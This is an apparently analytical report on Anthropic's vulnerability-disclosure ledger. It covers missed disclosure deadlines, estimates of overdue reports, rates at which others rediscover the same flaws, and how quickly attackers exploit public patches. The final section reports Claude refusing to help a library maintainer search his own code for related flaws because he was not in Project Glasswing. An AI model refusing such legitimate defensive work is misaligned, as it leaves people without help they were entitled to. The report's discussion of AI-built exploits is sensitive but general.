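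- a separate hash of the proof of concept, which here is the picture with the long caption

Anthropic marks a field as empty if it doesn't yet know the value. It also puts the fields in a fixed order and removes the spaces between them, since a stray space would change the hash. An attacker who suspects that the photo viewer has a flaw can't use the ledger to test the guess, because they would have to reproduce the entire file exactly.

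When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the file. A reader can download it, compute its SHA-3-512 hash and compare that with the hash in the ledger. If the two match, Anthropic hasn't altered the file since computing the hash, for example by changing Claude's original rating from high to medium after a maintainer complained. If the outside firm later changes its own rating, Anthropic shows the new one next to the original.

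A matching hash doesn't show when Anthropic found the flaw. The "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. The discovery time inside the file also comes from Anthropic. To prove that a hash existed on a certain day, a reader needs a copy of the ledger that somebody else had saved by then. This matters because Garrity found that Anthropic updated the ledger in occasional large batches, so even the reveal dates it listed didn't match the days when the findings appeared there.

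The hashed details don't include the date of the report to the maintainer. The deadline runs from that date, so a reader can't use the hash to check whether Anthropic published on time. The maintainer's copy of the report would be better evidence.

Withdrawn entries are another weakness. Anthropic never removes a hash, but it marks an entry as withdrawn if the finding was wrong, duplicated a known issue, or got a new hash after an edit. If it withdraws an entry before publication, readers see only the old hash and its date, not what the file contained. A finder could therefore hash several versions of a claim and later reveal only the one that proved correct. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, and a large number of withdrawals would look suspicious. But Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries in September, more than the 202 fixed ones, and readers can't tell from the hashes alone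 why Anthropic withdrew them.

The ledger is also incomplete by design, because Anthropic lists only the findings that it has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, and most of the 37,966 candidates have no public record.

### A FreeBSD flaw from fix to ledger

CVE-2026-4747 was a flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system often used on servers. It affected the code that checks who is asking for files over a network. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found it with Claude and reported it to the FreeBSD project.

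The FreeBSD developer markj (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, credited Carlini with the report and dated the fix 24 March 2026. A second developer reviewed the fix, the project's security officer approved it, and FreeBSD added it to the code on 26 March. The CVE record became public the same day, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). The record listed four affected FreeBSD releases and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". FreeBSD also issued its own advisory, SA-26:08.

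The final steps took two days, but FreeBSD's record of the fix doesn't include the date Carlini's report arrived. Readers therefore can't tell from the record how much of the 90 days the project needed, or whether the project could have met a 30-day deadline.

Under the new policy, Anthropic would generally have waited until 25 April to publish the full technical details. The wait would have hidden little from attackers, because FreeBSD's public note on the fix had already explained the mistake in three sentences. Anthropic mentioned the flaw when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, 12 days after the fix.

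In June, more than two months after the flaw became public, Garrity still couldn't find it in the ledger. Anthropic had either left it out or was still listing it as an anonymous hash. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src* (2026), published since then, shows that both Claude and FreeBSD rated the flaw high. It lists no rating from an outside firm, so Anthropic probably reported the flaw directly to FreeBSD.

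A reader can check that page against its hash, but the hash can't prove that Anthropic knew about the flaw before the public did, because Anthropic opened the ledger on 22 May, 57 days after FreeBSD released the fix. FreeBSD's note of 26 March is better evidence, since it credits Carlini with reporting the flaw.

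## Did Anthropic keep to its earlier 90-day deadline?

Anthropic missed its deadline for some of the flaws it had reported. On 16 November 2026, it acknowledged that some critical and high-severity flaws were still unpublished after 90 days, but it didn't say how many or why. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck had noticed the first overdue findings in June. Figures from Anthropic and Garrity suggest that between about 130 and 1,080 serious reports were overdue by November.

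### The first overdue findings

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Garrity's June and September posts end with an invitation to try its products. The company benefits if readers think the free public records are unreliable. But most of his figures come from Anthropic's own dashboard and ledger, where anyone can check them.

On 9 June, 18 days after the ledger opened, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed 90 days without publication. Another 168 would pass the 90-day mark within the next 30 days. He wrote that how Anthropic handled these would show whether the ledger was "a genuine commitment or just a footnote".

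Ten late findings aren't many, and some may have had the 14-day extension the policy allowed. The count is also approximate, because the ledger shows when Anthropic recorded an unpublished flaw but not when it sent the report, and Garrity doesn't explain how he dated the reports.

Anthropic had added nothing to the ledger since it opened. It had announced 88 published advisories, but the ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws. Garrity found that all 27 had a CVE record, but the ledger gave the CVE number for only 14. One of the missing numbers was for a flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform. Attackers are known to have used that flaw, so administrators needed to be able to look it up. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed its number.

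### Garrity's September comparison

In April, VulnCheck had expected Anthropic to publish a summary of Project Glasswing's results around July, and thought it would be "the real tell". On 8 September, Garrity was still working from the ledger, which Anthropic had just updated for the first time since May. Garrity sorted its entries by status:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 2,096 |
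| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |
| Total | 2,736 |

Garrity then compared the ledger with Anthropic's other totals. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. The dashboard also showed 462 advisories, while the ledger's entries had 82 CVE records and 77 GitHub Security Advisories. Anthropic's separate lists had only 70 CVE records and 49 GitHub advisories. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and hadn't reviewed it enough.

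Some of the mismatches may have innocent causes. Anthropic names a flaw in the ledger only when its disclosure window closes, which could be 45 days after the patch, so the dashboard should count more patched flaws than the ledger names. The separate lists may be shorter because one advisory can cover several findings. For example, a single advisory on Anthropic's dashboard covers three findings in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program.

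Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were valid, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. The comparison is weak evidence against the claim, because duplicates count as valid and a valid flaw can go unfixed for months.

His complaint about the ledger's reveal dates is stronger. Anthropic added findings in bulk, so a reader can't tell from those dates whether it published on time.

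In June Garrity called the ledger "a meaningful first step" and noted that Anthropic was the first organisation to do this work publicly enough for outsiders to examine. In September he described tools like Claude as "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws, but he didn't return to the 178 findings he had flagged in June. Neither post describes a case of Anthropic publishing an unfixed flaw because the deadline had passed.

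### Fixes that Anthropic hadn't published

Garrity's next post, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), reported that the ledger had gained only 15 fixed flaws between September and 2 November, bringing the total to 217. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presented the 217 as all the flaws that Project Glasswing had got fixed.

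That understates the number of fixes. The dashboard's count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. VulnCheck itself had found 442 CVE records it could attribute to Anthropic, more than twice the ledger's count of fixed flaws. Maintainers were releasing patches much faster than Anthropic was publishing the flaws.

Anthropic also seems to have been late in disclosing patched flaws. Under the old policy, the usual 45-day wait after a patch had ended by 23 October for the 421 flaws patched by 8 September. But on 2 November the ledger listed only 217 fixed flaws, so Anthropic may have been late with 204 or more. The number would be smaller if some were duplicates or had a longer wait because the patch was hard to install.

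One of the flaws disclosed late was in c-blosc2, a data-compression library. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026), the maintainer received the report on 27 March and released a patch the same day. The 45-day wait ended on 11 May, and the 90-day deadline was 25 June. Anthropic gives the reveal date as 17 August, 143 days after the report.

The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670. Anthropic uses "duplicate" there for a match with another of its own findings, so the increase is weak evidence that outsiders found the same flaws. VulnCheck, however, took it as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic waited.

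### How many serious reports were overdue?

Nobody outside Anthropic can count the overdue reports directly, but the published totals allow a rough estimate.

The low estimate assumes that only reports checked by an outside firm had a deadline. Anthropic had sent 467 of these by 22 May, and all were at least 178 days old on 16 November. Subtracting all 217 published fixes leaves 250 reports. In Garrity's September comparison, maintainers rated 51.3% of flaws critical or high. At that rate, about 130 of the 250 would be serious.

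The high estimate starts with every report on the September ledger, reviewed or not, which comes to 2,096 unfixed flaws and 202 fixed ones. By November, Anthropic had marked 28% of all ledger entries as duplicate or withdrawn, so the estimate removes the same share. It also uses the severity ratings of the outside firms, which rated 75.5% of findings critical or high.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
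|---|---|---|
| Reports included | 467 | 2,298 |
| After removing duplicates and withdrawals | 467 | 1,645 |
| After removing published fixes | 250 | 1,428 |
| Critical or high severity | about 130 | about 1,080 |

The low estimate is conservative because it leaves out every report sent after 22 May, and because some of the 217 published fixes came from reports that no outside firm had checked. The high estimate includes a few reports that were not yet 90 days old on 16 November. It would also be too high if most of the duplicates were among the older reports.

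### Why did Anthropic miss the deadline?

Anthropic hasn't explained the delay, so any explanation is an inference from its policy and its records.

The ordinary 14-day extension can't account for much of the delay. It gives a maintainer 104 days in total, and the reports sent by 22 May were far older than that. Anthropic can also adjust a deadline in "extenuating circumstances", and it may have done so for some flaws. But in November it described the overdue reports as exceeding the deadline in its policy, which would be odd if a later date had been agreed for them.

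Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, but doing so delays new reports without extending the deadline for those already sent. Anthropic may have informally given busy maintainers longer, but it hasn't said so.

Anthropic may have been reluctant to publish flaws that users couldn't yet patch. This plausibly explains why Garrity described no case of Anthropic publishing an unfixed flaw at its deadline. It doesn't explain the c-blosc2 delay, because a patch had been available from the first day.

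Limited staff is the best explanation for the delays in publishing patched flaws. Anthropic has blamed limited capacity only for delays in reporting, not in publication, but the bulk updates and mismatched totals suggest that its team was struggling to keep its records current. A mix of short staffing and reluctance most likely explains the delays in publishing unfixed flaws.

### What happens to the overdue reports?

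Anthropic said on 16 November that it was telling maintainers of software with overdue serious flaws that they had 30 more days. It would then publish the reports on its dashboard "in line with our updated policy starting January 1, 2027". It is unclear whether Anthropic will start publishing on 16 December, 30 days after the announcement, or wait until 1 January. Anthropic did not mention overdue medium and low-severity flaws.

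Zorz noted that these flaws were already past the 90-day deadline, which is three times as long as the new one. If Anthropic had reported the caption flaw in the photo viewer on 1 June 2026, the 90-day deadline would have been 30 August. With the extra time, the vendor would have until at least 16 December, 198 days after the report. Under the new deadline, a vendor that receives the same report on 1 January will have 30 days.

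Neither date had arrived by 5 December, and Anthropic's dashboard had no new update as of 21 November. Anthropic has published at least one flaw since the announcement. *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), dated 30 November, describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware (the built-in software that starts a server). Anthropic had helped to patch it, but warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. The case shows that Anthropic will publish a flaw before every user has installed the patch, but not what it will do when there is no patch.

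### Why enforcement matters

A deadline makes a vendor hurry only if the vendor expects the finder to publish the flaw once it passes. If Anthropic publishes nothing on day 91, the vendor learns that it can safely put Anthropic's next report behind other work. Shortening the deadline to 30 days doesn't change this, because the vendor still has no reason to expect publication.

A disclosure deadline is hard to keep because waiting often looks better in each individual case. Publishing an unpatched flaw puts the product's users at risk immediately, while much of the benefit comes later, when other vendors take their own deadlines seriously. A finder who considers one flaw at a time will therefore tend to wait, and vendors will come to expect it.

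Enforcing every overdue deadline at once would have a different drawback. Project Zero had published only 95 flaws that had no patch by July 2025, and Anthropic might have far more to publish. On 2 November, at most 412 flaws had a patch but weren't yet marked as fixed in the ledger. If the high estimate of 1,080 overdue serious flaws is right, at least 668 of them had no patch on that date. If the low estimate is right, all of them may have had one, and publishing them would add much less risk.

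By 31 January 2027, all 5,087 reports in Anthropic's November total will be at least 90 days old. On 2 November, 4,458 of those flaws had no known patch, although some of the unreviewed reports may have no deadline. The first 30-day deadlines under the new policy also fall on 31 January.

Anthropic could reduce the risk by first publishing the flaws that already have patches, then the unfixed ones in small batches on dates announced in advance. Maintainers would know that the deadline would be enforced, and attackers wouldn't get hundreds of unfixed flaws in the same week. But maintainers whose flaws were in later batches would get more time, so this would work only if Anthropic kept to the announced dates.

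## How likely is someone else to find the same flaw before it is fixed?

Anthropic's main reason for the shorter deadlines is that a flaw no longer stays private for long after the first report. It argues that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and says it is "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery". It gives no current or earlier rate, so the share of flaws that a second party finds could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 50%.

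If someone else finds only 1 flaw in 100 within 90 days, a vendor can use all 90 days at little risk to its users, but if the figure is 50 in 100, someone else will often know about a flaw before the vendor fixes it. In data from 2017, the chance of a second discovery within 90 days ranged from under 1% to about 20%, depending on the software and on who was looking. For one heavily searched project in 2026, it was probably close to 50%.

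### Two estimates from 2017

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study for the RAND think tank, Ablon and Bogart examined a private collection of 207 flaws spanning 14 years. After a year, about 5.7% had become publicly known because someone else found them.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two independent parties reported the same flaw to the same project. They used 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and 340 of them (12.7%) had a second report:

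| Software | Flaws | With a second report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

An earlier version of the study, summarised in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, gave a higher figure of 15% to 20% a year. The team lowered it three months later because some of the Chrome duplicates were the same flaw reported twice by Google's automated testing tool or by one person.

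The two studies' estimates differ mainly because they counted different things. The RAND study by Ablon and Bogart used flaws from a research group's private collection, which was meant to resemble a government's secret stock, so an attacker could use them. Most were in closed-source software. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to vendors, often for a reward, in open-source code that many others were searching at the same time. They also counted a flaw as rediscovered if any two people found it, while Ablon and Bogart counted only flaws in the private collection that also became publicly known.

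Anthropic mostly reports flaws in open-source software, so its situation is closer to the one Herr and colleagues studied. But Chrome and Android are among the most thoroughly searched programs in the world. The photo viewer with the caption flaw might go for years without anyone else looking at its code.

The chance of a second discovery also varies with severity. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for companies, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had a second report, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down. If that is still true, Anthropic is giving the longer deadline to the flaws that other people are more likely to find. It can still defend the shorter deadline for the most severe flaws because they do more harm.

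### From a yearly figure to a 30-day one

A yearly percentage doesn't directly give the risk during a disclosure window. If the chance of rediscovery is the same every day, the probability that somebody else finds a flaw within time *t* is

P = 1 − exp(−λ × t)

where λ is the average number of rediscoveries per flaw per year and *t* is in years. A yearly probability *p* can be converted into a rate with λ = −ln(1 − *p*).

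For RAND's 5.7%, λ is 0.0587. Ninety days is 0.247 years, so λ × *t* is 0.0145 and P is 1.4%. If Anthropic reports the caption flaw on 4 January, the chance that somebody else finds it is 0.5% by 3 February (30 days) and 1.4% by 4 April (90 days). On these numbers, the shorter deadline makes a difference for about one flaw in a hundred. Herr and colleagues quote RAND's own 90-day figure as below 1%, so the formula's estimate is slightly high here.

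If someone else instead finds half of all flaws within a year, the chance is 5.5% within 30 days and 16% within 90. For about one flaw in ten, that second discovery would come during the two extra months of secrecy.

### What happened at OpenSSL in 2026?

OpenSSL has one of the best public records of rediscovery, because the project usually credits everyone who reported a flaw and gives the dates.

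On 6 January 2026, AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, reported that OpenSSL could read up to 15 bytes too many from memory on certain processors. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported the same flaw 63 days later, on 10 March, according to OpenSSL's April advisory (2026). Fort, who works for AISLE, wrote in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that, as far as he knew, the two companies had never before independently found the same unknown flaw. He used the case to promote AISLE's product but also warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from a single example.

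OpenSSL published its fix on 7 April, 91 days after AISLE's report, and rated the flaw low severity. If AISLE had followed Anthropic's new rules, it would have aimed to publish after 45 days, on 20 February, which was 18 days before Anthropic reported the same flaw.

There is now more than one example. OpenSSL published further advisories in June (OpenSSL (2026)) and August, the latter posted by Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*. Together with April's, they cover 34 flaws:

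| Advisory | Flaws | With a second report | Second report within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 June | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| 25 August | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 34 | 13 | 9 |

A second report arrived for 38% of the flaws before they became public, and for 26% within 30 days. One flaw received six separate reports between 13 February and 30 March.

To get a rate from these dates, one can add up how long each flaw waited for a second report, stopping at the advisory if none came. The 34 waits total about 4.6 years. Thirteen second reports in 4.6 years is a rate of about 2.8 a year for each flaw, far above anything from 2017:

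| Assumption | Rate per year | Chance in 30 days | Chance in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart: 5.7% a year | 0.06 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Herr and colleagues: 12.7% a year | 0.14 | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Illustration: 50% a year | 0.69 | 5.5% | 16% |
| OpenSSL, April to August 2026 | 2.8 | 21% | 50% |

The rise since 2017 is probably real, although some of it may come from better records. Herr and colleagues found only two duplicates among 57 OpenSSL flaws from 2014 to 2016, but OpenSSL hadn't recorded every duplicate. For example, Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only Google's researcher. A difference in severity doesn't explain the rise. The older sample left out low-severity flaws, and when they are also left out of the 2026 sample, 5 of the remaining 10 flaws had a second report.

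These numbers are weak evidence for a general rule, partly because OpenSSL is an unusually attractive target. Two of the 13 duplicates were nearly the same mistake in neighbouring code, and three reporters sent in both, so they hardly count as separate cases. Only one of the 34 flaws was rated high, and it had a single reporter. OpenSSL also rarely says which tools people used, so the growth could partly reflect more people searching, with or without AI.

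Anthropic's reports to OpenSSL give a more direct test, because its deadline starts when it reports a flaw, not when someone first reports it. Gaynor reported eight of the 34 flaws. Other people had already reported three of those eight, 36, 45 and 63 days before he did. Only one of the eight was reported by someone else between his report and the advisory, 40 days after he reported it. The overlap was large, but most of it came before Anthropic's 30 days would have started. Eight flaws are too few to settle the question, but Anthropic could easily repeat the count across the 680 projects it has contacted.

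### Do other projects see the same thing?

In spring 2026, several maintainers on a security mailing list described duplicate reports. Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while those flaws were still secret. He was supporting another contributor, Jacob Bachmeyer, who thought flaws found by language models "should be considered already publicly known".

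Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once, which is close to OpenSSL's 38%. Both rates are well below what Bachmeyer's position implies, since about two thirds of the flaws in each project had only one known finder.

Another contributor, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), had seen little evidence of duplicates. This person had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If each report had a one-in-three chance of being a duplicate, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing none in 12 reports. Rediscovery must be rarer in that project than in Samba, unless its maintainers didn't mention the duplicates.

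Before Mythos Preview scanned curl, the project's maintainers had already used people and AI to fix hundreds of bugs. Mythos found one real vulnerability in 178,000 lines of code, and it was of low severity, CyberScoop reported. Earlier searches had probably removed most of what Mythos could have found. This fits Anthropic's view that different tools find the same flaws, though curl may also have had few flaws left for any tool to find.

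Anthropic's ledger also has some evidence. In June, Garrity noticed several entries whose patches predated Anthropic's report. He thought the maintainers might have fixed these flaws independently, or other researchers might have reported them first. A maintainer can also remove a flaw by accident while rewriting old code. A shorter deadline would have made no difference in any of these cases, because the fix came before the report.

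The ledger's 1,670 duplicates can't be used to estimate a rediscovery rate, because they are repeats among Claude's own findings. On a finding's page, though, Anthropic (2026) uses a "duplicate" verdict to mean that the issue was already known or that somebody had reported it separately. A total of those verdicts would be a useful start, but Anthropic hasn't published one. Mixing up the two meanings can distort the rate. When Herr and colleagues cleaned their data, partly by removing repeats from the same finder, their rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

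### Can other models find what Claude finds?

Duplicate reports show that two people found the same flaw, but usually not how they found it. A more direct test is to give different models the same software and compare the flaws they find.

Lebovic (2026), in *deepseek v4 thinks different*, tested two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, on ten hacking exercises. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without the developer's permission. A companion post, *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, compared GLM 5.1 with Claude Opus 4.6 on the same kind of exercise. The models had to find and exploit flaws that the testers had already found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM 5.1 did better overall.

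The models found some, but not all, of the same flaws. DeepSeek v4 Pro was weaker than GLM 5.1 by itself, but the two together found more flaws than either did alone. The exercises were also easier than a real search in one respect, because each target was known to contain a flaw worth finding.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concluded in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find its first 500 flaws. About four months after that model's release, an attacker could download a model with similar cyber capabilities and use it where no AI company could see or stop it.

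*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, came to a similar conclusion. It put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives only limited support for a shorter deadline. If only the newest closed model can find a certain flaw, open-weight models will be able to find it four to seven months later, after a 90-day deadline would have passed. The argument is stronger if the finding has been waiting in Anthropic's queue. If Claude found a flaw in September and Anthropic reported it in January, four months of the lag had already passed by the time of the report.

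The lag may also have shrunk since those tests. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Its developer, Z.ai, held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released them under a licence that lets people use them freely. One benchmark of known flaws doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 is as good as Fable 5 at finding new ones.

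Someone else may not need a comparable model to find the same flaw. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without such advanced models. Others could also use closed models from Anthropic's American competitors, which may lag behind Claude by weeks or not at all.

### Easy flaws go first

The formula treats every flaw as equally hard to find, but any tool that feeds the photo viewer a very long caption will crash it, while a flaw that appears only with an unusual combination of settings could stay hidden for a decade.

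If other people had found 5.7% of the remaining flaws in RAND's data each year, they would have found 56% of them all after 14 years. The actual figure was only 40%, according to CyberScoop. Presumably they found the easy ones early, and the rest were harder to find.

Suppose Anthropic reports 100 flaws. Twenty are easy to find, with a rediscovery rate of 10 a year each, and 80 are hard, with a rate of 0.1. Applying the formula to each group separately gives about 12 flaws rediscovered within 30 days and 20 within 90. If all 100 flaws had the same rate and 20 were still rediscovered within 90 days, only about seven would be rediscovered in the first 30.

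A 30-day deadline therefore prevents fewer rediscoveries than the simple formula implies. In this example, it comes too late for 12 of the 20 flaws that somebody would have rediscovered within 90 days. Chrome had an even sharper early peak, with 6.9% of its flaws reported a second time within a month and 9.5% within three months. Part of that peak is an artifact of the data, because people stop reporting a flaw once a patch is out. But the early risk is still far higher than the 0.9% that the formula gives for 30 days based on Chrome's yearly figure.

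The rate can also rise suddenly when a strong new model comes out, because many people may point it at the same popular projects in the same week. One OpenSSL flaw had four reports in six days at the end of March. A finder who reports a flaw just before such a release has much less time than average before someone else finds it.

### What if the second finder is an attacker?

Every duplicate in these records came from someone who reported the flaw to the people who could fix it. That kind of rediscovery doesn't harm users. Attackers don't report what they find, so nobody knows how many of them find the same flaws.

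If one in 20 second finders were an attacker, OpenSSL's rate of 2.8 rediscoveries a year for each flaw would include 0.14 by attackers. The chance that an attacker would rediscover a given flaw would then be about 1.2% within 30 days and 3.4% within 90. If there were as many attackers as honest finders, and they searched equally well, the chances would be 21% and 50%. The records of duplicate reports are consistent with either assumption about the number of attackers.

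Records of attacks don't settle this either. In its report on the first half of 2026, VulnCheck had confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws (1.3%), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That was roughly the same share as for flaws in general. Some of those attackers may have learned about the flaw only after it became public, and other attacks may have gone unnoticed.

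If the vendor still has no patch on day 30, publishing the flaw gives it to every attacker who reads about it. Even a 50% chance that one other party has found the flaw is much less dangerous, unless that party is hostile. A high rediscovery rate is therefore a good reason to hurry the vendor, but a weaker reason to publish before there is a patch.

Herr and colleagues suggested in 2017 that vendors should fix flaws sooner if the software had a high rediscovery rate. Anthropic could apply this idea to individual flaws by shortening the deadline for a flaw when the maintainer receives a second report of it. That would press maintainers to fix the flaws that are demonstrably easy to find, and leave more time for the rest. It would depend on maintainers telling Anthropic about duplicate reports, which some would be reluctant to do if it gave them less time. It would also miss any flaw that only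 an attacker had rediscovered.

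## How quickly do attackers use a flaw once a fix is public?

A public fix shows attackers where to look for the flaw. They have exploited some flaws within hours of publication and others only after months, but they never exploit most of them. Anthropic will now withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch, instead of 45. Whether withholding them helps users depends on how quickly attackers act.

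### Why a patch gives the flaw away

Anyone can read the changes to an open-source program. If the new version of the photo viewer rejects captions longer than 100 characters, a reader can guess that the old version mishandled them. A closed-source vendor releases only the finished program, but a skilled person can compare the old version with the new one. In both cases, the attacker can study a few changes instead of the whole program.

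The attacker still has to work out how the mistake could do harm and then build a working exploit. That used to take expertise and often weeks of work, but AI models can now do much of it. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) cites a 2024 test on 15 known flaws. An agent built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when given their public descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the open-source models of the time and commercial scanners exploited none.

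The agent in that test worked from descriptions, not patches, and today's models are far stronger. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) notes that in April 2026 Mythos Preview turned known flaws into working exploits within hours under controlled conditions. The research review *SoK* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits for browser flaws at a rate close to Mythos Preview's on one benchmark. So experts and the customers of a few AI companies are no longer the only people who can build difficult exploits. Laboratory tests can't show how often attackers use this ability on new patches.

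### How can the average be minus seven days?

The most quoted measurement is "time to exploit", from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. It is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack, and it is negative if the attack came first.

Suppose attackers use one flaw 40 days before its patch, a second flaw 9 days after its patch, and a third 10 days after. The mean is (−40 + 9 + 10) / 3, or −7 days, even though two of the three attacks came after the patch.

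Mandiant also estimates that the mean time from a patch's release to exploitation was −7 days in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher concluded that exploitation routinely happens before a patch is out.

In 2023 the mean time to exploit was still positive, at five days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. But most exploited flaws in Mandiant's sample were already zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before a patch was available. Mandiant looked at 138 flaws that were disclosed that year and known to have been exploited, and 97 of them (70%) were zero-days, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post by matthewnichols (2024) on Google's security forum.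 The mean's later change from positive to negative therefore does not show when zero-days became typical.

It is less clear which flaws the 2025 figure covers, and Kutscher doesn't give a number. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) bases its metrics on the firm's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, but Help Net Security credits the time-to-exploit series to Google Threat Intelligence Group, a sister team that tracks exploited flaws more widely. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) report that this team counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. A surge in zero-days can't explain the 12-day fall in the mean time to exploit between 2023 and 2025, because the number of zero-days also fell slightly.

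AI probably isn't the main explanation either, because most of the fall in the mean came before 2024, and Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. The true gaps are probably shorter than the recorded ones, since the first attack on a flaw often goes unnoticed or unreported, as Google Cloud warned in an earlier analysis.

The 41 flaws from 2023 that attackers first used after the patch are more relevant to Anthropic's wait after a patch than the zero-days are, because withholding details can't stop an attack that has already happened. Attackers used 12% of these 41 flaws within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine. The other 18 or so had no known attacks during the first month, when most of their users could have installed the patch.

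### What happened in the first half of 2026?

VulnCheck's figures are more recent and measure something different. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted from the publication of a flaw's CVE record to the earliest evidence of an attack. A CVE record can appear before, with or after the patch. Rapid7, another security company, measures how long it takes for a flaw to reach the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a much shorter median than Garrity's:

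| Source | Measured from | Measured to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known attack | Mean of −7 days in 2025 |
| Garrity | CVE record | Earliest evidence of attack | Median of 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Entry on CISA's list | Median of 5 days and mean of 28.5 days in 2025 |

These results are compatible because each source covers a different set of flaws. Garrity's set includes many flaws in WordPress plugins and other software that CISA never lists. All three leave out flaws with no known attacks, which are the great majority. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 exploited flaws to its list for every 100 new CVE records.

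Garrity's median had fallen from 120 days in 2025, so attacks were coming sooner overall. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from about 29% to 23%. That only returned the share to its 2024 level of 23.6% (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*).

The number of flaws attacked in their first month is the best test of whether AI is helping attackers exploit new patches. Attackers targeted about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, and Garrity found this was in line with 2024 and 2025. Meanwhile, the number of new CVE records had grown by 45% in six months. If many attackers had been using AI to turn patches into exploits, the first-month total should have risen, but it had not done so by the end of June.

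Garrity acknowledged that some attacks from that period will come to light only later. His data also end before GLM-5.3 came out. The record for Anthropic's own findings is reassuring so far, since he knew of 126 CVE records from Project Glasswing and a confirmed attack using only one of those flaws.

### Ten minutes in August

Some individual cases have been much faster. Anil Madhavapeddy helps maintain cohttp, a library for serving web pages from programs written in the OCaml language. In August 2026 he received a private report, through the trading firm Jane Street, of a flaw that could let a visitor read files outside the folder a website is supposed to share. Somebody had found the flaw with Claude Fable.

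Madhavapeddy asked Claude to look for related problems in the same code, but Claude refused on security grounds because he wasn't part of Project Glasswing. DeepSeek V4 Pro did the search and found several. His AI agent also built an exploit for his own test server in under a minute.

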